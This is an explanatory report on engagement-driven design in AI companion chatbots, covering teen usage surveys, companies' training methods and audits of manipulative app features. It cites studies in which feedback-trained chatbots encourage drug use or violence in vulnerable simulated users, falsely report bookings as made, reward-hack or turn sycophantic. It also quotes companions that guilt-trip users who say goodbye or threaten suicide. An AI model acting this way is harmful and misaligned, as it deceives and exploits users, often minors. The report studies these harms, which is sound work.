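# Addictive design in AI companions and the United States Senate's response

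## What are AI companions, and what does it mean to call them addictive?

An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a continuing personal or emotional relationship with its user. It may play a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a cartoon character, and the conversation continues from one day to the next. Replika, one of the best-known apps, dates from 2017. The market grew fast after 2022, once large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) had made fluent conversation inexpensive to produce. Many users are teenagers. Bereaved parents have sued companies, and members of the United States Senate have proposed bills that would bar minors from AI companions or restrict how companies design chatbots for them. Much of the case for those bills rests on the claim that companions are addictive.

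### The products

Dedicated companion apps offer little besides the relationship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audits five popular ones and cites a count of active apps across the market, which rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Replika, one of the five, gives each user a single animated character in a room the user can decorate. On Character.AI, users write their own characters or pick from those other people have written, including celebrities and anime figures. Chai has a similar catalogue. Michael Robb, who has studied teenagers' use of these apps for the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, calls Character.AI the most popular companion platform among teenagers. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to suicides.

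Other companions are built into services that people already use for something else. MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* noted the arrival of companions from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025. Meta has character chatbots on its platforms, and the advocacy group ParentsTogether addresses them in its advice to families.

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for many tasks, but some people use them for company, which makes it hard to separate them from AI companions. For *What Parents Can See* (2026), Berkane, Bischops and colleagues collected 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of companions, and they included general-purpose chatbots whenever someone used one for companionship, venting, role-play or therapy. The paper describes Snapchat's My AI as a system built for social conversation but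 lists it among the general-purpose assistants in its search terms. This overlap is a bigger problem for a statute than for research, because a statute's definition of a companion determines which companies it binds.

### How a character comes to seem familiar

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, a word or part of a word at a time, following patterns it picked up in training. On its own it retains nothing from earlier chats, so the app has to supply that information. Each time the user sends a message, the app gives the model a longer text containing a written persona (name, age, history, manner of speaking), some stored notes about the user, the latest part of the conversation, and, at the end, the new message. The model continues that text with a reply in the persona's voice. Suppose a girl mentions on Monday that she has a chemistry test. The app saves a note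 about it and includes that note in the text it gives the model on Thursday. The model then produces a question about how the test went, and to her it looks as if somebody has been thinking about her all week.

Users of companion apps can set a character's appearance, gender, age and background story, and sometimes its "thoughts", according to Rauh and colleagues. Paradot's characters have a job, a city and a list of likes. Replika opens with a long questionnaire about the user's wishes and mental health, and it has a "diary" feature. The researchers think the diary and the stored memories strengthen the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed.

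### How many teenagers use them

Estimates for American teenagers run from about one in eight to nearly three in four. The high figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey for Common Sense Media, and the low one from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Common Sense Media published two more surveys in 2026. One is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), and the other is a wider media census, which its Youth AI Safety Institute summarised in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Two other large surveys reached the public through news reports. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of American students by the JED Foundation, a mental health nonprofit. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI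 Companions* (Gault, 2026) covers a Gallup poll of young people in 16 countries.

| Source | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13–17, spring 2025 | "Digital friends or characters", including ChatGPT or Claude used that way | 72% ever; 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Any chatbot, with each use asked about separately | 64% use chatbots; 16% for casual conversation; 12% for emotional support or advice |
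| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Any AI, including search summaries | 86% any AI; 67% chatbots; 37% of AI users discuss feelings or personal problems with it |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 aged 9–17, published October 2026 | AI chatbots and companions together | 77% of teenagers ever; 47% at least weekly |
| OPB, on the JED Foundation | 5,500 students aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Chatbots used as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds, who also use them for schoolwork |
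| Gault, on Gallup | More than 16,000 aged 15–22, published November 2026 | AI used as a companion | 33% |

Much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. Robb and Mann gave respondents a definition that covered ChatGPT and used chatting about your day as an example, so a teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad afternoon could reasonably report having used a companion. In the same survey, 46% of teenagers described companions as a tool or program, and only 33% reported any social use: 18% to practise conversation, 12% for emotional or mental health support, 12% for role-play, 9% as a friend and 8% for romance or flirtation. Pew's figure for emotional support or advice is also 12%, so the two surveys agree where their questions overlap, even though their headline figures differ widely.

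The 37% in the March 2026 survey is a share of AI users. As a share of all the children in the sample, it is about 32%, still far above 12%. Growth in use over the winter may explain some of the difference, but discussing "your feelings or personal problems" is also a looser description than getting emotional support. The younger children in the sample can't explain the difference, since 16- and 17-year-olds had these conversations most. Only 5% would take a personal problem to a chatbot before going to a person.

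The word "companionship" seems to put people off. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of adults had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew did not offer teenagers companionship as an answer. The JED Foundation's figure, by contrast, is broad because it combines companionship with use in moments of stress. It groups a student who asks ChatGPT whether one bad test will ruin a grade average with one who has an AI girlfriend.

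Averages also hide differences between groups. McClain and colleagues found that 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers, though the margin of error for Black teenagers is nearly eight percentage points.

ChatGPT was the chatbot that teenagers used most in Pew's autumn 2025 survey, at 59%, according to ETCentric's *Pew Research*. iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025) ranks Character.AI fifth, behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot. Most teenagers who turn to a chatbot for comfort are therefore probably using a general-purpose one. Read cautiously, all these numbers suggest that a large majority of American teenagers use chatbots, that somewhere between an eighth and a third talk to them about their feelings, and that roughly a tenth treated one as a friend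 in 2025.

### Four claims in one word

None of these figures shows that anyone is addicted. People who call companions addictive may be making any of four claims:

1. Companies build the products to raise engagement, meaning how often, how long and how actively people use a product, as the company measures it.
2. The features they build do raise engagement.
3. Some users become dependent.
4. That dependence harms them.

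Either claim can be true without the other. A company can try to increase engagement and fail, and a lonely teenager can become dependent on a chatbot that nobody tuned for companionship.

The best evidence of whether companies build for engagement is internal: the targets that product teams work to, the measurements that decide which version of a model ships, and the testimony of staff. The finished app provides only partial evidence. Rauh and colleagues found substantial "dark patterns" in all five of the apps they audited, and they describe these as aimed at revenue and engagement. But they define a dark pattern as any interface that manipulates choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, "regardless of designer intent", so the audit is good evidence of what the apps contain but weaker evidence of why companies designed them that way.

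Showing that a feature increases engagement requires comparing people who have it with similar people who do not, ideally by assigning the feature at random. Long sessions alone are weak evidence of this, since an app may simply attract people with a lot of time and nobody to talk to. An increase in engagement is also not bad in itself, since a good novel can keep people up at night too.

Dependence is a condition of the user, and hours of use measure it poorly. It is distinct from emotional reliance and compulsive use. Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or support in place of other sources. Dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to give up and that causes distress or harm when it continues or stops. Compulsive use is repeated use that the person has tried and failed to control. A widow who talks to Replika every evening but would not mind if it shut down is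 emotionally reliant on it, but neither dependent nor compulsive. To find evidence of dependence or compulsive use, researchers have to ask people whether they have tried to stop and what happened when they did, preferably more than once over some months, as some studies of teenagers have begun to do.

Surveys seldom distinguish addiction to a companion from other kinds of reliance on AI. Common Sense Media counted a child as showing signs of "AI dependency" if at least one of three statements applied: a month without AI would be hard, homework is difficult to start or finish without it, or AI sometimes seems to understand the child better than most people do. By that measure, 29% of young AI users and 52% of daily users showed signs of dependency. A girl who cannot begin an essay without ChatGPT would be counted even if she has no AI companion. Berkane and colleagues started with one code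 for attachment and another for dependence and compulsive use, but merged them because the two were hard to tell apart in real posts.

The October 2026 census looks reassuring by comparison, though I would not rely on it much. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, only 11% of teenage users enjoy AI "a lot". When asked to name the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube.

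Those answers cover every use of AI, including homework, so a small group of heavily attached companion users could go unnoticed in them. People can also keep going back to things they no longer like, so low enjoyment does not rule out compulsion.

The claim of harm needs the most evidence. Dependence already involves some distress or harm, so the claim must be that dependent users also end up with worse sleep, schoolwork, friendships or mental health than they would have had without the chatbot. The surveys show only correlation. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than monthly or never. Gault reports that Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend. In the JED Foundation's data, students who turn to AI when in distress report poorer mental health and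 more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. All three groups of researchers warn that they cannot tell whether AI use leads to these problems or results from them. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist quoted by OPB, thinks both may happen, with unhappy children seeking out chatbots that then make matters worse, but she bases this on preliminary data.

Better evidence would come from following the same children from before they start using AI companions, or from randomly assigning some of them to cut down. A sudden withdrawal of the product could also provide evidence. Character.AI cut off many teenagers at once when it ended open-ended chat for minors, and measurements of how they were doing before and after would be informative, if anyone took them.

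## How do companies train and tune chatbots for engagement?

Companies make chatbots more engaging in two main ways. They can give different versions to different users and keep whichever people use more, or they can train the model on signs that a user liked a reply, such as a further message or a thumbs-up. Chai and Meta have both published accounts of using these methods on companion characters. OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but it has explained how user ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter users in April 2025.

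### Where the money comes from

Character.AI earns most of its money from a $9.99 monthly subscription, and Sacra's *Character.AI* puts its annualised revenue at $30 million in July 2025. The fee is flat, so a subscriber who sends five thousand messages a month pays the same as one who sends fifty, but costs much more to serve because every reply uses computing power. Long sessions are therefore not profitable in themselves, and the company has most to gain from getting subscribers to renew. Still, the subscription offers faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls with characters, and few people would pay for those unless they used the app a lot.

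Revenue from in-app purchases depends more on the keenest users, because they keep buying extras. Linky AI took in about $700,000 from in-app purchases in a single month, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

Advertising income grows with the number of ads people see. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads at the bottom of answers for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More answers therefore give OpenAI more places to show ads. By May 2026, OpenAI was planning to extend the test to five more countries. The company promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, doubts that users could trust a model fine-tuned to bring in advertising revenue.

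De Freitas (2026) writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companion apps "typically monetize engagement", which gives companies a reason to discourage people from leaving. This motive doesn't prove that a company acted on it, but Chai describes on its website research on larger models, begun in November 2025, "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime".

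### Comparing versions on live users

The simplest method is an A/B test, which needs no special training. A company randomly assigns users to two versions of its chatbot and compares how much each group uses its version.

Meta tests new versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of this model and gives their goal as raising two measures of engagement. "Breadth" is the share of periods in the test week in which the average user was active. "Depth" is the total engagement of those who were active at all. A typical test gave the new model to 10% of traffic and the old model to another 10% for seven days. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 beat the model they were tested against, and the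 largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

These results are good evidence that changing the model alone can change how much people use a companion. They are weaker evidence about the kind of use. The paper does not specify whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else, and a week is too short to tell whether the extra use lasted or whether people were later glad of it.

### Scoring replies by whether the user continues

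Companies use A/B tests to identify the better of two versions of a chatbot. To build a better version, they train a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and scores the chatbot's latest reply. The reward model learns from labelled examples, but paying people to rate tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive. Chai Research, the company behind Chai, got labels for free from its own chat logs. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards and as unengaging if the conversation ended there.

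Once trained, the reward model estimates how likely a user is to keep chatting after a given reply. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose a boy types that he is going to bed. One candidate is "Good night," and another is a question about what he was going to say about his sister. If earlier users tended to answer that sort of question and to leave after a good night, the boy sees the question, even though no one at the company wrote a rule to delay users' bedtimes.

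Small changes in the probability that a user continues a conversation have large effects on its length. If the user sends another message with probability p after every reply, the first message is certain, the second has probability p, the third p², and so on, so the average number of user messages is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.90, the average conversation has 10 user messages. Raising p to 0.93 cuts the chance of stopping after each reply from 10% to 7% and brings the average to about 14, an increase of 43%. At 0.96, the average would be 25. Real users get tired or have to leave, so p is not really constant, but the calculation shows how replies that look barely different to a reader can add a lot to the time people spend.

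### The Chai experiment of 2023

Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Their reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They drew training sets of up to 24 million replies from a collection of 50 million partial conversations. Chai then gave some users the plain chatbot and others a version that generated four candidate replies and sent the one a reward model scored highest.

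A reward model trained on 12 million replies made conversations 51% longer in short tests, which ran for about twelve hours or until enough sessions had accumulated. The paper reports a largest gain of 70%. To measure retention, the team followed separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with no reward model. One predicted whether the user would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third predicted both together.

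| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 users came back on day 30, a 30% rise would bring that number to 13.

Surprisingly, steering away from replies that people wanted to replace (the middle row) raised retention about twice as much as predicting continuation did, even though it hardly lengthened conversations. Time spent and return visits are therefore separate targets, and a company can change one substantially with little effect on the other.

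The random assignment and large groups are strong evidence that the method worked on Chai's users. However, the paper is rough, with an "X" in place of some numbers, and Chai was testing its own product. Longer conversations in 2023 also don't necessarily mean a more manipulative chatbot, because GPT-J often wrote poor replies and some of the gain probably came from discarding them. The tests with star ratings suggest this too. A reward model targeting at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one targeting only the top rating had no clear effect.

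Popularity also helps a company tune its chatbot for engagement, because every new user supplies more training data. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added 5 points.

### What companies have disclosed since

Chatbot designers sought engagement before large language models existed. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, notes that the designers of XiaoIce, an earlier social chatbot, optimised it for sustained engagement. Since 2023, companies have been able to train for engagement more directly.

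According to the timeline on its website, in May 2023 Chai went beyond picking the best of several replies and trained the chatbot itself, using reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends", which means raising p in the sum above. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

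Chai began picking from eight candidates in December 2023, and it credits later training methods with engagement gains of 20% in March 2024 and 15% in March 2025. It also began mixing models, and *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) reports that a blend of three moderate-sized models beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on engagement among Chai's users. After another upgrade in December 2025, Chai reported that screen time and revenue had both risen by 25%, and it reports revenue of $70 million a year in 2026. Chai's website is partly a recruiting advertisement and gives no details of the tests behind these percentages, so they deserve some caution. The company's stated aim is easier to believe, since it has little reason to invent a goal that its critics hold against it.

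Meta's approach relies less on raw user behaviour. Nie and colleagues paid annotators to compare replies and choose the more engaging one, and based the main reward on those choices. They found signals from live users too noisy to serve as the main reward, but used two of the five they tried to help choose training examples: the chance that a user writes back within ten minutes and the chance of a thumbs-up. For each message taken from real traffic, a model wrote several replies, a reward model scored them, and the best went into the training set if it scored high enough.

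The reward model trained on user traffic rated Version 12's replies above the previous version's about 71% of the time, but in the live test depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly moved. Version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model without pleasing users, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Among other things, it used far too many emoji. *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes another developer's work on companions, warns that reward models with a single score are notoriously prone to reward hacking. After Version 12, Meta's team treated win rates above 65% as a danger sign.

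### Training on thumbs-up ratings

A thumbs-up seems a safer training target than a long conversation, since the user has chosen to approve. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeated the same cycle many times: the chatbot replied, the simulated user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved kind of reply more likely.

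Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. In a travel-booking task where the booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the failure, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

In those runs every simulated user gave ratings that a chatbot could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background information in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this even when the background did not describe those users as gullible.

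Two safeguards did not solve the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began deceptively talking users out of their trips instead. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

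All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do the same. It does show that training can go wrong even if only a few users reward bad advice. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problem, though even these are much smaller than the chatbots people use now.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

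Five months after that paper, a milder version of the problem affected real ChatGPT users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, OpenAI counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

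OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of how an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. In a shorter post, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

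OpenAI's review did not stop the release. The model did well in standard evaluations, none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and A/B results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let personality problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

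A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a less flattering account of that choice, comparing the company to someone turning a dial and inadvertently destabilising some users' minds. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the released version won the A/B tests because people came back more often, and management released it despite a warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. This account and OpenAI's agree on the main events but differ over how much return visits mattered, though OpenAI's own post lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track.

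Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the problem went beyond one badly weighted signal. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment in which Lowe called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

### Can manipulation emerge without anyone intending it?

Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If some people approve of flattery, or stay longer when a character declares its love, the chatbot will come to do both more often, even if nobody at the company wants that.

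Real conversations contain patterns that this kind of training could pick up. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs that included some extremely heavy users. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as they did after other messages. False claims by the chatbot to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations. Romance may not have caused the extra length, since people who enjoy it may talk more anyway. But a reward model trained on continuation would probably score romantic replies highly either way. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale at Chai. A VoiceRank summary of a podcast that Chai sponsored describes engagement-trained chatbots starting to end every message with a question.

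Companies can test their models and fix what goes wrong. Meta did this with version 12, but that case was easy because users disliked the result and engagement fell. When a harmful reply makes people stay, the same test counts it as a success. Roughly this happened with GPT-4o, when the ratings and the A/B test favoured the sycophantic model and only the testers' unease counted against it. A company can catch such failures only if it measures harm separately and lets the result block a release. Meta has safety classifiers and adversarial testers who can stop a release. But the main measures that Nie and colleagues list for tracking replies are traits such as length, emoji, refusals, preachiness and positive tone, and none of them covers dependence.

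There is therefore strong evidence that training can make chatbots manipulative without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that this has happened in products on sale. Williams and colleagues produced manipulation targeted at vulnerable users only in simulations, and OpenAI's failure was sycophancy towards users in general. Nobody has publicly shown that this sort of training has led a commercial companion to single out its most vulnerable users.

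The term "unintended" also has limits. Chai and Meta chose engagement as a goal and said so in writing, even if they never wanted manipulation. Since April 2025, it has been hard for any company that trains on user approval to claim that it didn't expect sycophancy.

### What the companies reply, and what outsiders can check

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. When it announced advertising in January 2026, the company said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

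That may well be true, but engagement also includes how often people return. The August 2025 post says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Two months later, The Decoder reports, the company was aiming to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. In Chai's table, retention rose by a quarter while conversations hardly got longer, which shows that bringing people back and keeping them talking can be quite separate goals. People do return to useful things, but a return rate doesn't distinguish users who find ChatGPT helpful from those who have tried to give it up and failed. Tracking the rate is also not the same as training a model on it.

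Outsiders can study how a chatbot behaves. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses real transcripts of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to infer the set of rewards that would best explain their replies to vulnerable users. This can show that one product comforts users where another challenges them, but it can't establish what the company trained for, because a chatbot may act as if it had been rewarded for something that nobody scored. Character.AI showed no dominant strategy, probably because its users write the characters.

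Behaviour that a chatbot shows to only a few users is even harder to find. Williams and colleagues point out that a search for it has to use conversations like those the model was trained on, which usually only the company has. Chai, however, released its conversations, labels and models in 2023, so other researchers could examine that system directly. For most products, the weights given to different rewards, the A/B test results and the reasons for choosing one version over another remain private unless the company publishes them, an employee reveals them, or a court orders their disclosure.

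## Which design features keep users talking, and do they work?

Researchers who installed companion apps found many features that could plausibly keep people talking, but they have tested few of them. The best evidence is about how a companion replies when the user says goodbye. In one experiment, adults stayed in the chat for an average of 98 seconds after the most effective reply, compared with 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell.

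The features fall into two groups. Interface features are parts of the app outside the conversation, such as notifications, daily rewards and paywalls. Conversational features appear in the character's messages, such as a question at the end of every reply or a plea not to leave. A daily reward is stronger evidence of what the company intended than a plea not to leave, because someone at the company has to decide to build the reward. The plea may come from the company's instructions, from training on engagement, or from the user who wrote the character.

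### Rewards, notifications and paywalls

Many of the interface features are familiar from mobile games. A daily reward gives users some in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, so that a day away feels like a small loss. A streak counts consecutive days of use and returns to zero after a missed day, which makes a long one painful to break. Badges and levels give people something to complete, and notifications bring back users who were not thinking about the app. Typing bubbles, the moving dots that suggest somebody is composing a reply, give users a reason to wait for it. With paywalled intimacy, users get to know a character for free and then have to pay for its photos, its memories or a romance.

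Rauh and colleagues looked for dark patterns and humanlike design in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose these five from a list of more than 130 apps because these had the most users among those that simulate relationships and let people customise the character. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script through each app on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. The script had three rounds: creating an account and a character, exploring the app without a subscription, and then subscribing, trying the paid features and cancelling. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. At least two team members annotated each recording.

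The team marked 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 involved missing or misleading information, 100 involved how the app presented choices, and 89 fitted neither group. The team separately marked 171 instances of humanlike presentation and tested how each character responded to a message about unsubscribing and deleting the app.

| App | Dark patterns | Humanlike presentation | Daily reward | Relationship levels | Response to the message about deleting the app |
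|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | Yes | Yes | Asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | Yes | Yes | "Why would you do that?" |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | No | No | A mildly guilt-inducing message in which the character walked away |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | Yes | Yes | A picture of the character with a blank expression |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | No | No | "Wait, please don't go!" |

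The totals are a poor way to rank the apps because an app with more screens has more places for dark patterns, and a trivial pattern counts as much as a serious one. Many of the patterns also concern money more than time. Over half of those involving choices presented the options unequally, typically with a large "subscribe" button and a small X for declining.

Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for turning notifications on. Linky also puts its daily reward on its subscription page, so users see the subscription offer whenever they collect it. It has leaderboards and a game in which users spend in-app currency on randomly drawn cards. Leftover currency gives users another reason to come back, since they can't use it anywhere else.

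Some paywalls appear just when the user is likely to be most curious or attached. Paradot shows a notice that the character is forming memories, and a user who taps to see them gets a pitch to upgrade. The paid character is also advertised as "smarter, more emotionally aware". Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens. In Replika, Linky and Paradot, levels track the "relationship", and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

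The audit can't show whether these features keep users talking, because the team observed the apps and not their users. It also covers only a new user's first experiences, so it would miss any features that appear only after months of use.

### Questions, early affection and unprompted messages

Conversational features rely on users' ordinary manners. Ignoring a question at the end of a message feels rude. An unprompted message starts a conversation the user had not planned. A character that declares its affection early gives users a relationship to lose before they have decided whether they want one. A character that seems hurt by a goodbye makes leaving feel unkind.

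In the five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, characters tended to claim a bond with the user very soon after the first exchange, and messages expressing vulnerability or longing were common from the start. Of the 171 instances of humanlike features, 61 gave the character inner states such as emotions or desires. Another 46 presented it as able to act in the physical world, for example by suggesting a walk or a coffee together. Apps without a daily reward still prompted people to return, through notifications or messages expressing worry about their absence. In the small set of app store reviews the team checked, people praised humanlike features more often than they complained about them.

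In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships by interviewing users rather than auditing apps. Their 16 participants had each begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen shared excerpts from their chats, in response to prompts about key moments such as a bedtime conversation. Six of the 16 had their romance with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok, so these behaviours are not confined to dedicated companion apps.

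Participants reported that their companions ended nearly every message with a question. When one man told his Grok companion that talking to it had lifted his low mood, it asked whether he felt warmth or just relief and invited him to stay for more sweet talk. A woman's romance began when her chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner" and then asked if she would be willing. When another woman visited her real boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with somebody else. A Kindroid user tried to leave but went back because the characters waved and moved their mouths when they talked.

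One participant's companion would block her angrily after an argument, and she had to win him back. The app limited the number of free messages each day, and quarrels used them up quickly, so she often had to pay to make up with him.

One Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it, which frightened her enough that she avoided AI relationships afterwards. Another user had created the companion and modelled it on a mentally ill character in a novel, so the threat may have reflected the source material more than any attempt by Character.AI to retain her. However, the company still supplied the model and let it produce the threat.

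Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews are good evidence of what users experienced but can't establish why companies designed the products that way. The sample probably overrepresents dramatic stories, since the researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, and let participants choose which chats to share. Even so, the study documents tactics that a short test of a new account could easily miss.

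### What happens when the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which they don't do with most apps. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls this a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave. An app can use that moment to delay them.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often users say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness companion Flourish, and in 12% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment. The share rose with the number of messages and passed 50% in some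 of the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are especially likely to say goodbye.

The team then audited how six companion apps reply to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, in a new account or conversation each time. The researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", which is a little misleading because the apps were real but no human user was trying to leave.

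Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six categories and agreed on almost all of them. The percentages below are shares of those replies and add up to more than 100 because some replies fell into more than one category.

- **Premature exit (34%)** suggests that the user is leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?"
- **Emotional neglect (21%)** implies that leaving will hurt the character.
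- **Emotional pressure to respond (20%)** puts questions to the user that demand an answer, such as where they are going.
- **Fear of missing out (16%)** hints at something worth staying for, such as a selfie the character has just taken.
- **Physical or coercive restraint (13%)** describes the character holding the user back or refusing permission to go.
- **Ignoring the goodbye (3%)** means carrying on as if the user had not sent it.

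PolyBuzz produced such replies most often, after 59% of goodbyes, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

Some of these replies are manipulative only under a broad definition, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. But even without the premature-exit replies, about a quarter of the goodbyes to the five apps would still have drawn one of the other tactics.

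The ranking is surprising because Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it has been the most open about training its chatbot to prolong conversations. Training for engagement evidently does not have to produce clingy goodbyes, and a company that avoids them may still be optimising hard for engagement in other ways. Some of the differences between apps may come from the characters, because the researchers chose popular ones at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time, shows that a companion app can be built without pressing users to stay when they say goodbye.

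Neither the paper nor the Harvard Gazette article includes a response from the companies.

### Do manipulative goodbyes work?

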